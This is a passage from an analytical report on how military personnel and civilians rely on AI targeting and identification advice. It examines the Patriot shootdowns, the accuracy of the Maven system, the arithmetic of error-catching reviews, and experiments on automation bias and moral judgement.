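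Srinivasan and Thomason measured both errors, accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice, in the same doctors. In each of 30 cases, the doctors gave a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's advice and then made a final choice. They learned the right answer after each case and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. On their own the doctors were right 74 per cent of the time and the AI 71 per cent, so neither was clearly more accurate.

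The figures below cover cases in which the doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's.

| Error | At the extreme of trust | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a wrong AI diagnosis | 26% when trust was high | 8% |
| Rejecting a correct AI diagnosis | 68% when trust was low | 40% |

Rejecting good advice was the more common error throughout, although the debate is mostly about over-reliance. Each condition had only 20 doctors, and reading a written case is very different from watching a drone feed. The doctors also found out within seconds whether the machine had been right, which target reviewers often do not. A reviewer may never learn what was in the truck, and without that feedback, trust in the machine can become much higher or lower than its performance justifies.

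### Two shootdowns

On 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. Patriot's computers classify the objects that its radar detects, and the operators see the results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the operators believed the battery was under attack and fired in self-defence.

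Military aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded radio challenge and could have shown that the icon was wrong. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the Tornado's IFF had failed, probably because it lost power, although it appeared to the crew to be working. The lack of a reply was equally consistent with a missile and with an aircraft whose transmitter was broken.

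The British defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Caplin (2004)). The criteria programmed into Patriot for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too wide, and the rules of engagement weren't robust enough to protect friendly aircraft. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* also lists firing doctrine, crew training and the battery's "autonomous" operation. "Autonomous" here seems to mean that the battery was working apart from the wider network, since FlightGlobal connects this to the battery's communications equipment.

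A Patriot battery shot down an American fighter during the same campaign, bringing the deaths to three. In another incident, an American pilot bombed a Patriot radar that was wrongly tracking his aircraft. According to Fox News, Patriots also appear to have destroyed nine Iraqi missiles. Two of about eleven shootdowns therefore hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, investigated and concluded in its summary that the systems had too much autonomy and that the troops should have had a larger part in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews.

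The crews' reliance on a wrong classification explains only part of what happened. Horowitz and Kahn describe an error in an automated aid combined with an organisational practice of defaulting to the automated settings. An MIT thesis by McCarthy likewise analyses the Tornado's loss as a failure of the controls around the crew. A crew doesn't need to be unusually credulous to fire if it has trained to trust the system and has lost the link through which others might correct it.

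In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* rejected correct data from the Aegis system and shot down an Iranian airliner.

In both cases people believed they were under attack and had little time. Stress didn't consistently make them trust the machine more or less. It may have made them stick to the answer they already had, which came from the computer in 2003 and from the crew's own expectations in 1988. Two cases can't prove this, but a general instruction to trust the machine less might have saved the Tornado and would not have helped the airliner.

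### How accurate is Maven's recognition?

Whether a reviewer should lean towards the machine depends on how often it is right. The most quoted figures date from 2024. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, while analysts with the 18th Airborne Corps managed 84 per cent. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives these numbers and credits Bloomberg, where Manson had published the feature *AI Warfare Is Already Here* that year. The figures are now out of date because developers have since retrained the software many times.

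Even in 2024, a single percentage didn't show how much the success rate varied by terrain. The training data was heavily weighted towards deserts, and the rate was lower elsewhere. Manson said on a podcast with Bateman that in early 2022 the algorithms hadn't been adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks, and that teams gathered new satellite images and retrained the algorithms overnight.

"Accuracy" can also mean the share of objects the software finds or the share of its detections that are correct. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports about 80 per cent accuracy for the first drone-video algorithm after a week of combat trials, yet Kraus reports that early detections were wrong more than half the time. Both could be true. Suppose there are 100 trucks in the footage, and the software draws boxes around 80 of them and around 100 rocks and sheds. It has found 80 per cent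 of the trucks, but 56 per cent of its boxes are wrong. A reviewer who has heard only the first figure will trust the boxes too much.

More recent official accounts are more positive but give few numbers, and no newer percentage for recognition appears to be public. Cogbill gave Maven a "C" in 2024. He also said the corps retests the algorithms every 90 days against a 2020 baseline, so the Army must have a long series of results. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* refers to "high accuracy", and MeriTalk reports that the agency has accredited one of Maven's models under formal evaluation criteria. CSIS writes that the system's performance has by all accounts improved dramatically since the 2023 and 2024 exercises.

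A new figure would still need a description of the task, because a model could be excellent at recognizing tanks but poor at telling one type from another. Pierson points out that general analysis often requires only knowing that an object is a tank, whereas targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90, both Russian-designed tanks. Confusing the two can have legal consequences and lead to escalation.

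### Counting the errors that get through

Because current error rates are unavailable, this example uses only invented numbers to show how review affects the final list. The software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Reviewers reject 60 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones.

They reject 60 wrong targets and approve 40. They also reject 45 right targets and approve 855. The approved list has 895 targets, of which 40 (4.5 per cent) are wrong. The next table compares this error rate with the rate under weaker review.

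| Wrong targets that reviewers catch | Wrong targets approved | All targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because nobody reviews | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 20 per cent | 80 | 935 | 8.6% |
| 60 per cent | 40 | 895 | 4.5% |

Review makes the approved list more accurate only if reviewers can tell wrong targets from right ones. Reviewers who catch 20 per cent of the wrong targets turn down 65 nominations, yet the approved list is only slightly more accurate than the machine's own. Rejecting one nomination in five at random would not improve the list at all, because 80 of the remaining 800 targets would be wrong, the same 10 per cent as with no review.

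The number of wrong targets grows with the number of nominations, even when the percentage that are wrong stays the same. If 10 per cent of 5,000 nominations are wrong, reviewers who catch 60 per cent of the errors let 200 through, and reviewers who catch 20 per cent let 400 through. The catch rate may also fall as volume rises, because reviewers have less time for each nomination. If a rise from 1,000 to 5,000 nominations cut the catch rate from 60 per cent to 20, wrong approvals would rise tenfold, from 40 to 400.

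Applying these rates to the 13,000 targets struck in Iran would produce an unsupported estimate, because nobody has published what share of those targets were wrong.

### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer could check the 895 approved targets. If that reviewer works independently and also catches 60 per cent of the wrong ones, they would remove 24 of the 40 remaining errors, leaving 16. If they also reject 5 per cent of the right targets, as in the first check, about 43 more right targets would be lost, but the share of wrong ones on the final list would fall to about 1.9 per cent.

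Suppose the second reviewer sees the first one's approval, assumes that a competent colleague has done the work and signs. All 40 errors remain, yet the two arrangements look identical on paper because each folder carries two names. A second reviewer who checks half the folders properly and approves the rest without checking would leave about 28 errors. The second reviewer defers for the same reason that the machine's label was persuasive, but now also has a human's agreement to rely on.

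The figure of 16 is also optimistic because it assumes that the second reviewer has a fair chance of catching whatever the first one missed, and some errors are invisible to both. Suppose 30 of the original 100 errors come from a database that still lists buildings as barracks years after they became clinics. The other 70 are ordinary misidentifications, and the first reviewer catches 60 of them. That again leaves 40 errors, but now 30 are stale records and ten are ordinary. An equally skilled and fully independent second reviewer will probably catch eight or nine of the ten. That reviewer will find all 30 buildings listed as barracks in the same database, so about 31 wrong targets survive instead of 16.

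Both people did their jobs, but they relied on the same misleading record as the machine. Keating reports that outdated data was the likely cause of the American strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people. Merging more feeds on one screen doesn't necessarily help with this kind of error. If three databases contain copies of the same outdated entry, reviewers will see three sources that agree.

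## In experiments, how often do people follow wrong advice about a target?

The catch rates of 20 and 60 per cent in the examples above were invented. Real rates have to come from experiments, where the researchers know in advance which recommendations are wrong. Three studies have given people random advice about a military target and counted how often they changed their minds, with headline figures from 3.9 to 67.3 per cent. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each study counted, though people also behaved differently across the three.

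### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the wings and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right.

Participants then completed ten test rounds, with ten or seven seconds in each to identify a partly hidden aircraft. After answering, they received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could keep their answer or change it. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. In about one in nine rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer stood. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so it was right about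 half the time regardless of how well tested the adviser was said to be.

The main measure was how often people switched their answer after the advice, which they did in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn tested their theory about knowledge of AI by scoring each person on two quiz questions, how much they had heard or read about AI, and their experience with programming and AI products. They then estimated how often people at each level switched when the adviser was an AI.

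| Measure of AI background | Switching at the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Reliance rises and then falls on every measure, as the theory predicted, but both changes are modest and the estimate of the fall depends on few people. Only 25 of 9,000 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on a combined 0-to-1 scale. The 16 per cent in the bottom row appears, from the published coefficients, to be the estimate for a score of 1, but nobody scored above about 0.9. At 0.9, the same formula gives roughly 19 per cent, almost the same as for people who know nothing about AI.

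A more serious problem is that the curve counts people who dropped a wrong answer for a right one, and so used the adviser well, together with people who did the reverse. An appendix to the study comes closer to measuring errors. It reports how many switches led to the right answer among people who did badly in practice. The share rose from around 50 per cent among those with the least AI background to nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. Since the advice was random, 50 per cent suggests no ability to tell good advice from bad. The rise is better evidence than the curve that knowledge helps.

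When an AI advised them, participants who got every practice picture wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time, while those with a perfect score switched 18 per cent of the time. By comparison, a harder picture raised switching by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as well tested raised it by about 1.7.

The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, and random guessing would average 2.5. Many participants were therefore close to guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to follow advice from a source that has supposedly been tested extensively. Some of what the study calls automation bias may be a sensible response by people who couldn't do the task.

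### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the American army's officer academy. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey for a very small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They counted errors only in the rounds with AI advice and easier pictures, in which the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft.

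Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 trials, or 3.9 per cent. Civilians did so in 143 of 1,592, or 9.0 per cent. The two groups rejected right advice at almost the same rate, 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians.

The paper then gives a second pair of figures for following wrong advice, 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. These come from a regression, a statistical method that compares the groups while allowing for differences in age, sex, practice score, and views on and knowledge of AI. The figures doubled mainly because the denominator changed, rather than because of those adjustments.

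Each person had five easy rounds, and four of the nine possible kinds of round involved an AI. At that rate, we would expect about 524 easy AI trials for the cadets and 1,560 for the civilians, close to the 516 and 1,592 in the first calculation. So the first calculation seems to include every easy AI trial, even though the advice was right in about half of them. The regression used only the trials with wrong advice. Halving the first calculation's denominators gives 20 out of 258 for cadets (7.8 per cent) and 143 out of 796 for civilians (18.0 per cent), nearly the same as the regression's estimates.

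A commander who wants to know how often people follow the machine when it is wrong should therefore use 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. The estimate for cadets is fairly imprecise because it depends on about 20 errors, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent. The interval for civilians runs from 15.0 to 21.3 per cent, so the two don't overlap.

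The same arithmetic casts doubt on the figures for rejecting right advice. If about 258 of the cadets' trials had right advice, then 229 rejections would mean that cadets rejected it almost nine times in ten, which is hard to believe given that they identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly. The paper probably defines following advice as switching to it, so a cadet who already had the right answer and kept it after the AI agreed would count as having rejected the advice.

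If that is what happened, many of the responses counted as rejections were agreements. We then couldn't rely on the paper's findings that people reject right advice far more often than they accept wrong advice, or that cadets and civilians are equally averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

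### Did training make the difference?

Cadets were misled less than half as often as civilians. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI probably explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. News coverage was less careful, as in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). The experiment compared two groups that differed in many ways, including training, and did not train anyone itself.

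The most obvious alternative explanation for the gap is skill at the task. Cadets averaged 77 per cent in practice and civilians 52 per cent, so the typical cadet could often see that the AI was wrong, while the typical civilian was nearly guessing. The gap remains after the regression controls for practice scores, but this is weak evidence against the explanation, because two people who both scored four out of five could differ a lot in how well they understood the task.

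Something about the cadets seems to have helped them, but the regression gives little reason to think it was their knowledge of AI, as one version of the training explanation holds. Cadets did know much more about AI than civilians, averaging 0.41 on the combined scale against 0.25. If that knowledge protected them, people with higher scores should have followed less wrong advice, but AI background had almost no relation to errors once the regression accounted for whether someone was a cadet or a civilian.

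The difference between the cadets and the civilians could come from who the cadets were before they arrived at West Point. West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of the cadets invited by email completed the survey, so the participants may have been unusually diligent. The civilians came from nine countries, and the regression doesn't adjust for nationality. They also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and people had seen many more AI mistakes by 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The first point is fair, but the experiment also measures willingness to trust an AI.

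One result does fit the training explanation. Cadets switched 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser had supposedly had extensive testing and 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. Civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. (The paper's summary statistics give higher overall rates, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians, so the contrast is safer to use than the exact rates.) Asking whether a system has passed its tests is a good habit, and West Point tries to teach it, but it couldn't help in this experiment because the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one.

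Testing the same cadets before and after training, or comparing new cadets with those about to graduate, would distinguish between these explanations much better than comparing cadets with civilians.

### A robot that disagreed at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people could not go back to the evidence. In the first, 135 undergraduates took part in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each. Every photograph had a symbol that meant either enemies or civilians. One photograph then came back without its symbol, and the student had to remember which one it had carried.

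The student answered and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A human-shaped robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, then agreed or disagreed. The student answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had said when introducing itself that it could process such images but could make mistakes. But it did not analyse the images, and it disagreed in half the rounds regardless of whether the student was right.

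Students reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases when the robot disagreed, and kept their answer 98.8 per cent of the time when it agreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of rounds, but after the robot disagreed their final answers were right in only 53.8 per cent, barely better than chance. The robot's physical presence made no measurable difference.

The 58.3 per cent includes some reversals that were corrections, so it is not the rate at which people followed bad advice, though it is often read that way. The published figures allow a rough estimate of each kind of reversal, if the robot contradicted right and wrong answers equally often. Out of 100 disagreements, the student would have been right in about 72 and wrong in 28. For there to be 58 reversals and 54 right final answers, students must have abandoned about 38 of the 72 right answers and corrected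 about 20 of the 28 wrong ones. They therefore gave up a right answer about 53 per cent of the time and a wrong one about 72 per cent of the time. Students had some sense of when they were wrong, but not nearly enough to make up for the robot's useless advice.

The second experiment moved the task online, with 423 American adults. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answers 67.3 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The same arithmetic suggests that they gave up about 70 per cent of their right answers. This estimate is less reliable, because it implies that people gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, whereas Holbrook and colleagues found the opposite.

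### Putting the results on the same basis

The headline figures have different denominators, so comparing them directly doesn't show how readily students and cadets follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues' 3.9 per cent is a share of all easy trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right or agreed with the cadet. Holbrook and colleagues' 58.3 per cent, for students, is a share of disagreements only.

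A better comparison starts with 100 wrong recommendations. If cadets' first answers in the test were as accurate as in practice, they would be right in 77 cases and wrong in 23. In the 23, the AI makes the same mistake as the cadet, who will almost certainly keep that answer. In the other 77, the regression figure implies that the cadet switches to the AI's answer 11 per cent of the time, or in about eight cases. So about 31 of the 100 wrong recommendations become the cadet's final answer. The table applies the same steps to each group.

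| Group | Published headline figure | Right answers given up after wrong advice (estimate) | Wrong recommendations that became the final answer (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | 3.9% | 11% | 31% |
| Similar civilians | 9.0% | 35% | 66% |
| Students with the robot | 58.3% | 53% | 66% |
| Online adults with the robot | 67.3% | 70% | 80% |

The true figures for cadets and civilians could be higher or lower, because the practice rounds had no time limit and gave feedback that may have improved people's later answers.

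The last column is the closest to a reviewer's job, because a wrong target goes forward whether the reviewer dropped a right answer to follow the machine or had already made the same mistake. By that measure the civilians did about as badly as the students, although their headline figure is less than a sixth of the students'. The cadets did clearly better than everyone else, but they would still have let through almost a third of the machine's mistakes, mostly because they made the same mistakes themselves. Teaching people to recognise aircraft might have caught those shared mistakes, but teaching them to resist the machine wouldn't have.

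### Why some people gave way more often

The results still differ after the adjustment. Civilians in the aircraft study gave up perhaps a third of their right answers, while participants in the robot study gave up half or more.

Access to the evidence probably explains part of this. In the easy aircraft rounds, the picture showed enough to answer the question, and participants could compare it with a guide. In the robot study, the symbol was gone by the time the robot spoke, so people had to rely on their memory of something they had seen for two-thirds of a second. An analyst with the drone footage open is more like the participants in the aircraft study, while a commander who reads a summary of the footage is more like the participants in the robot study.

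Students who were less sure of their first answer were also more likely to change it when the robot disagreed. Average confidence in first answers was about 55 out of 100 overall, about 66 among students who then kept their answer, and about 49 among those who changed it. Those who changed it were still at about 48 afterwards, so they had switched without being convinced. Holbrook and colleagues also gave no feedback during the mission, so nobody could discover that the robot was guessing. In the online experiment, people rated the robot as better at the task than themselves.

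The robot's face and voice had little effect on how often people reversed their decisions. The online experiment compared a human-shaped robot that gestured and made eye contact with a talking machine and with a machine that gave its verdicts in a text box. People reversed their decisions 67.9 per cent of the time for the humanoid, 68.9 per cent for the talking machine and 65.1 per cent for the text box. The robot had another advantage over the advisers in the aircraft study because it was the participant's partner throughout and had agreed with them in the practice round. In the aircraft study, the adviser could change from one round to the next.

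People can follow wrong advice even when they have the evidence in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent, and the most experienced radiologists' share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got most of those cases wrong while doing their own job. The result is a reason not to assume that trained targeting staff would behave like the cadets.

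### Studies of military personnel

The largest recent experimental study with military participants suggests that they trust AI too little. *Black Box Warfare*, by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. The researchers built a replica of an AI decision-support system used in targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

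Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause heavy civilian harm. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that the experiment found no evidence of automation bias and criticizes legal scholars for often assuming the bias without testing for it. He adds that a single study should be interpreted cautiously.

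The complaint is fair, and the study is valuable because its participants and interface are much closer to real targeting than students and robots are. But it measured willingness to approve recommendations, not whether people caught wrong ones. If soldiers approved 70 per cent of an officer's recommendations and 60 per cent of a machine's, they would trust the machine less than the officer but might still approve most of its mistakes. For the same reason, it is hard to say whether the extra detail was an improvement. It raised approval of the machine's recommendations relative to the officers', which is good only if the machine's recommendations are right. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely.

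In 2024, an Australian team (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*) showed 81 officer cadets and trainee officers a series of 20-second video clips in which a stranger approached friendly troops, and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had AI-style labels on the people and objects, and some of those labels were wrong. The labels, right or wrong, had no statistically significant effect on whether participants made the correct decision.

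Correct labels didn't measurably improve participants' decisions, although there was plenty of room for improvement. In one set of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logit model (the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes), they imply that in the clearer footage participants were right about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger carried the rifle, but only about 29 per cent of the time when the stranger carried the camera.

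Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants relied on what they saw, and that warning them beforehand that the labels might be wrong may have made them ignore the labels altogether. With 81 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. Still, the Australian study, in which participants could watch the stranger for themselves, is a useful contrast with the robot experiment, where people followed the adviser despite a similar warning that it could be wrong.

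No published experiment appears to have given serving targeting staff wrong recommendations and counted how many they accepted.

### What the experiments left out

Every participant in the three main studies judged one target at a time, each chosen by someone else. None had to decide which folders to open from a ranked list of 200 candidates, so the studies can't show whether a high position in a list makes people less critical.

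These experiments also measured only errors of commission. In the aircraft studies, people who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer, so Kahn and colleagues could not test for errors of omission. An experiment on omission would need a scene with several objects, including one the machine had failed to mark.

The advice in all three studies was also wrong about half the time, which is more often than any army would accept. People check a machine less when it is consistently accurate, so reviewers who see one mistake in 50 may well miss a larger share of the mistakes than these participants did. But a reviewer who works with the same system for months can learn where it fails, which nobody could do in 10 or 12 rounds.

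The sessions were also short. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, while a reviewer may be in the tenth hour of a night shift. The closest evidence on fatigue comes from *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection. Tired participants used an automatic cueing tool about as sensibly as rested ones, but they were more confident in their false alarms. That is a bad sign for any procedure that relies on reviewers to ask for a second opinion when they feel unsure.

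Participants also worked alone, so the studies can't show whether a second reviewer would catch a mistake or defer to the first. Kahn and colleagues suggest team experiments as a next step, partly to test what happens when standing procedures call for more trust in the machine than its accuracy warrants.

Finally, nobody could be killed in these experiments. Holbrook and colleagues showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously. Participants were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than an identification of enemies. Real stakes might make reviewers even more cautious, as the Israeli results on civilian harm suggest. They might also make reviewers less cautious, if they believe that the launcher on the screen is about to fire at friendly troops.

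## Does machine advice change moral judgement and the sense of responsibility?

A reviewer can identify a target correctly and still make a bad decision about it. Suppose a rocket launcher is parked beside a block of flats. Someone has to decide whether destroying it is worth the likely harm to the residents, and a machine's recommendation to strike could affect that decision without causing anyone to misidentify the launcher. Experiments on such decisions are harder to score than experiments on recognising aircraft because there is often no agreed right answer, so researchers mostly have to compare what people decide with and without advice.

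### Belgian cadets as drone operators

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack. In the morally difficult trials, an attack would kill enemies but would probably also harm civilians or infrastructure, and holding back could endanger allied troops. The other trials were easy. Attacking was clearly justified when there were enemies and no civilians at risk, and clearly unjustified when there were no enemies or the risk was too high. The cadets completed one block of trials without AI, one with an "aggressive" AI and one with a "conservative" AI.

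In the morally difficult trials, the AI's input influenced the cadets' decisions. The researchers also measured the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. Researchers can measure it explicitly by asking people how responsible they feel. The usual implicit measure is people's estimate of the delay between pressing a key and hearing a tone. People tend to judge the delay shorter when they chose the action freely, so researchers treat shorter estimates as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

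Implicit agency rose in the morally difficult trials, while explicit responsibility fell when the cadets worked with either AI. It fell even with the conservative one, so the cadets weren't just blaming the machine for attacks it had urged. Working with a machine may be enough to make people feel less responsible, whatever it recommends.

### Fifteen seconds or four

In a follow-up, *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), the same group gave 36 Belgian cadets and officers either 15 or 4 seconds for each decision. Any AI advice appeared after they read the scenario and before they chose. They then rated their responsibility from −100 (not at all responsible) to 100 (fully responsible).

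Participants' average rating of their own responsibility was 75.2 without AI and 69.1 with it. It was 73.3 when they had 15 seconds and 70.8 when they had four. These differences are statistically significant but small. The six-point difference between working with and without AI is 3 per cent of the scale, and participants with AI advice still felt largely responsible.

Participants attacked in 96 per cent of the trials where attacking was clearly justified, 2 per cent of those where it clearly wasn't, and 60 per cent of the morally difficult ones. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of AI or time pressure on these rates. The advice may still have influenced individual decisions, because the average could stay the same if the AI persuaded some people to attack and others to hold back. The researchers take the lower responsibility ratings under time pressure as support for the idea that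 pressure leads to over-reliance, but a rating of responsibility doesn't show whose judgement someone followed.

*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint that appears to use the same task, is a better test because some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. AI support made cadets and officers more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, but time pressure did not increase this effect. But Salatino and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions caught fewer of an automated adviser's mistakes when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. Perhaps four seconds is enough to notice an obviously wrong suggestion but not a subtle one. If so, the preprint's result about time pressure may not apply to the plausible errors a targeting system is likely to make.

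According to the supplement to *Split-Second Decisions*, five experienced officers judged 55 of 128 scenarios morally demanding. Five other officers then said whether they would attack in each of the 55, and the researchers kept 15 in which at least one would. These officers chose to attack 20 per cent of the time. If the follow-up used the same scenarios, its mostly young participants attacked about three times as often as the experts. Experience might explain the gap, or it might be easier to attack in a simulation than to endorse an attack in a questionnaire. Either way, the gap is a reason to be cautious about applying results from cadets to senior approvers.

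### A robot adviser and a human one

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied advice from a familiar partner. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an adviser who helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. The researchers randomly assigned 41 cadets a humanoid robot adviser and 21 a human one. Each cadet then chose one of five options in an imaginary war.

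| Option | Approximate total deaths |
|---|---|
| Sacrifice all soldiers, save all civilians | 6 million |
| Sacrifice most soldiers, save most civilians | 6 million |
| Sacrifice some of each | 5 million |
| Sacrifice most civilians, save most soldiers | 5 million |
| Sacrifice all civilians, save all soldiers | 4 million |

After this first choice, the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. Tossell and colleagues call this utilitarian advice, because it judges an option only by its total outcome. The cadets chose again. The same adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and the cadets made a final choice.

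Thirty of the 62 cadets (48 per cent) changed their answer after the first recommendation, mostly in the direction it favoured. The share who changed was 49 per cent among those advised by the robot and 48 per cent among those advised by the human. After receiving the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 cadets changed again, 16 of them back to their original answer.

The similar rates don't prove that robots and humans are equally persuasive. With only 21 cadets in the human group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points. Both kinds of adviser also gave their recommendations in writing, and one cadet couldn't remember who the human adviser was.

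It is also unclear how much of the change came from the advice. Tossell and colleagues had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds because they had to answer again. Every cadet received the civilian-protection advice second. Their return could therefore reflect the strength of that argument, a preference for their original view or a habit of following the latest recommendation.

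Nineteen cadets ended up more protective of civilians than they had been at the start and only one ended up less so, which habit alone doesn't explain. Wolff's 2026 dissertation on moral dilemmas outside the military found something similar. AI and human advice had comparable influence, but advice to follow a moral rule reliably changed people's choices, while utilitarian advice had little effect. Machine advice may therefore sway people more easily towards restraint than towards accepting more civilian deaths.

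At either stage, no more than 8 per cent of the cadets' written explanations amounted to saying that the cadet was just following the adviser. One cadet wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Those who changed their answers often gave the adviser's argument as their own reason, for example that an option had the fewest deaths. An approver influenced by a machine could likewise give a sincere justification for a strike without mentioning the machine.

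### Does trusting one's own eyes protect people?

The Australian shoot-or-not experiments, by contrast, seem to suggest that machine advice does not change moral judgement, since AI-style labels made no significant difference to officer cadets' decisions. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes two rounds of testing. The first 54 cadets saw clear footage. The researchers suspected that the labels had made no difference because the rifles and cameras were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips and tested 27 more cadets. Again, the labels made no significant difference.

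The cadets may simply have relied on what they saw, as Dobos and colleagues suggest, which could explain why their results differed from the Belgian and American ones. A gunner can look at a man's hands to see whether he has a rifle, but looking can't tell him how many civilian deaths destroying a launcher would justify. Someone who has to weigh harms may therefore be more easily swayed by a machine's advice.

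The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. Blurring the footage should have made the cadets less sure of themselves, yet they reported more confidence than in the clear round, so the second round didn't test what happens when people stop trusting their eyes. Half of the labels were also wrong, and many cadets said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. That loss of trust could produce the same result even if the cadets had no special faith in their own senses.

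The two tasks also differed in that the Australian labels named objects, while the Belgian AI recommended actions. An experiment could test these explanations separately by showing the same clips with either a label ("rifle") or a recommendation ("shoot"), and by adding bystanders to half of them.

The Australian cadets' mistakes with the camera show that being confident in what they saw didn't make them accurate. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues estimate that, in blurred footage with a wrong label, about four-fifths of cadets would have shot a person in military clothing who was holding the camera. They conclude that participants hesitated to pull the trigger, but their estimates suggest the opposite. They attribute the mistakes to the camera's unusual shape, which is reasonable.

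What the cadets said about the labels didn't match their measured behaviour either. When the labels were wrong in the blurred round, cadets said in 45 per cent of answers that the labels had affected their decision negatively and in 22 per cent that the effect was positive, but the analysis found no significant effect. The American cadets rarely said they were deferring to their adviser, yet about half changed their answers. Users' own reports are therefore a poor measure of whether a machine influenced them.

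### What American officers say they trust

For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed officers in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many of the military's future generals and admirals. Nearly 100 gave usable responses, according to his summary in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology in a war against a major power and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, randomly varying nine features, including precision, human control and civilian deaths, to estimate how much each one changed the rating.

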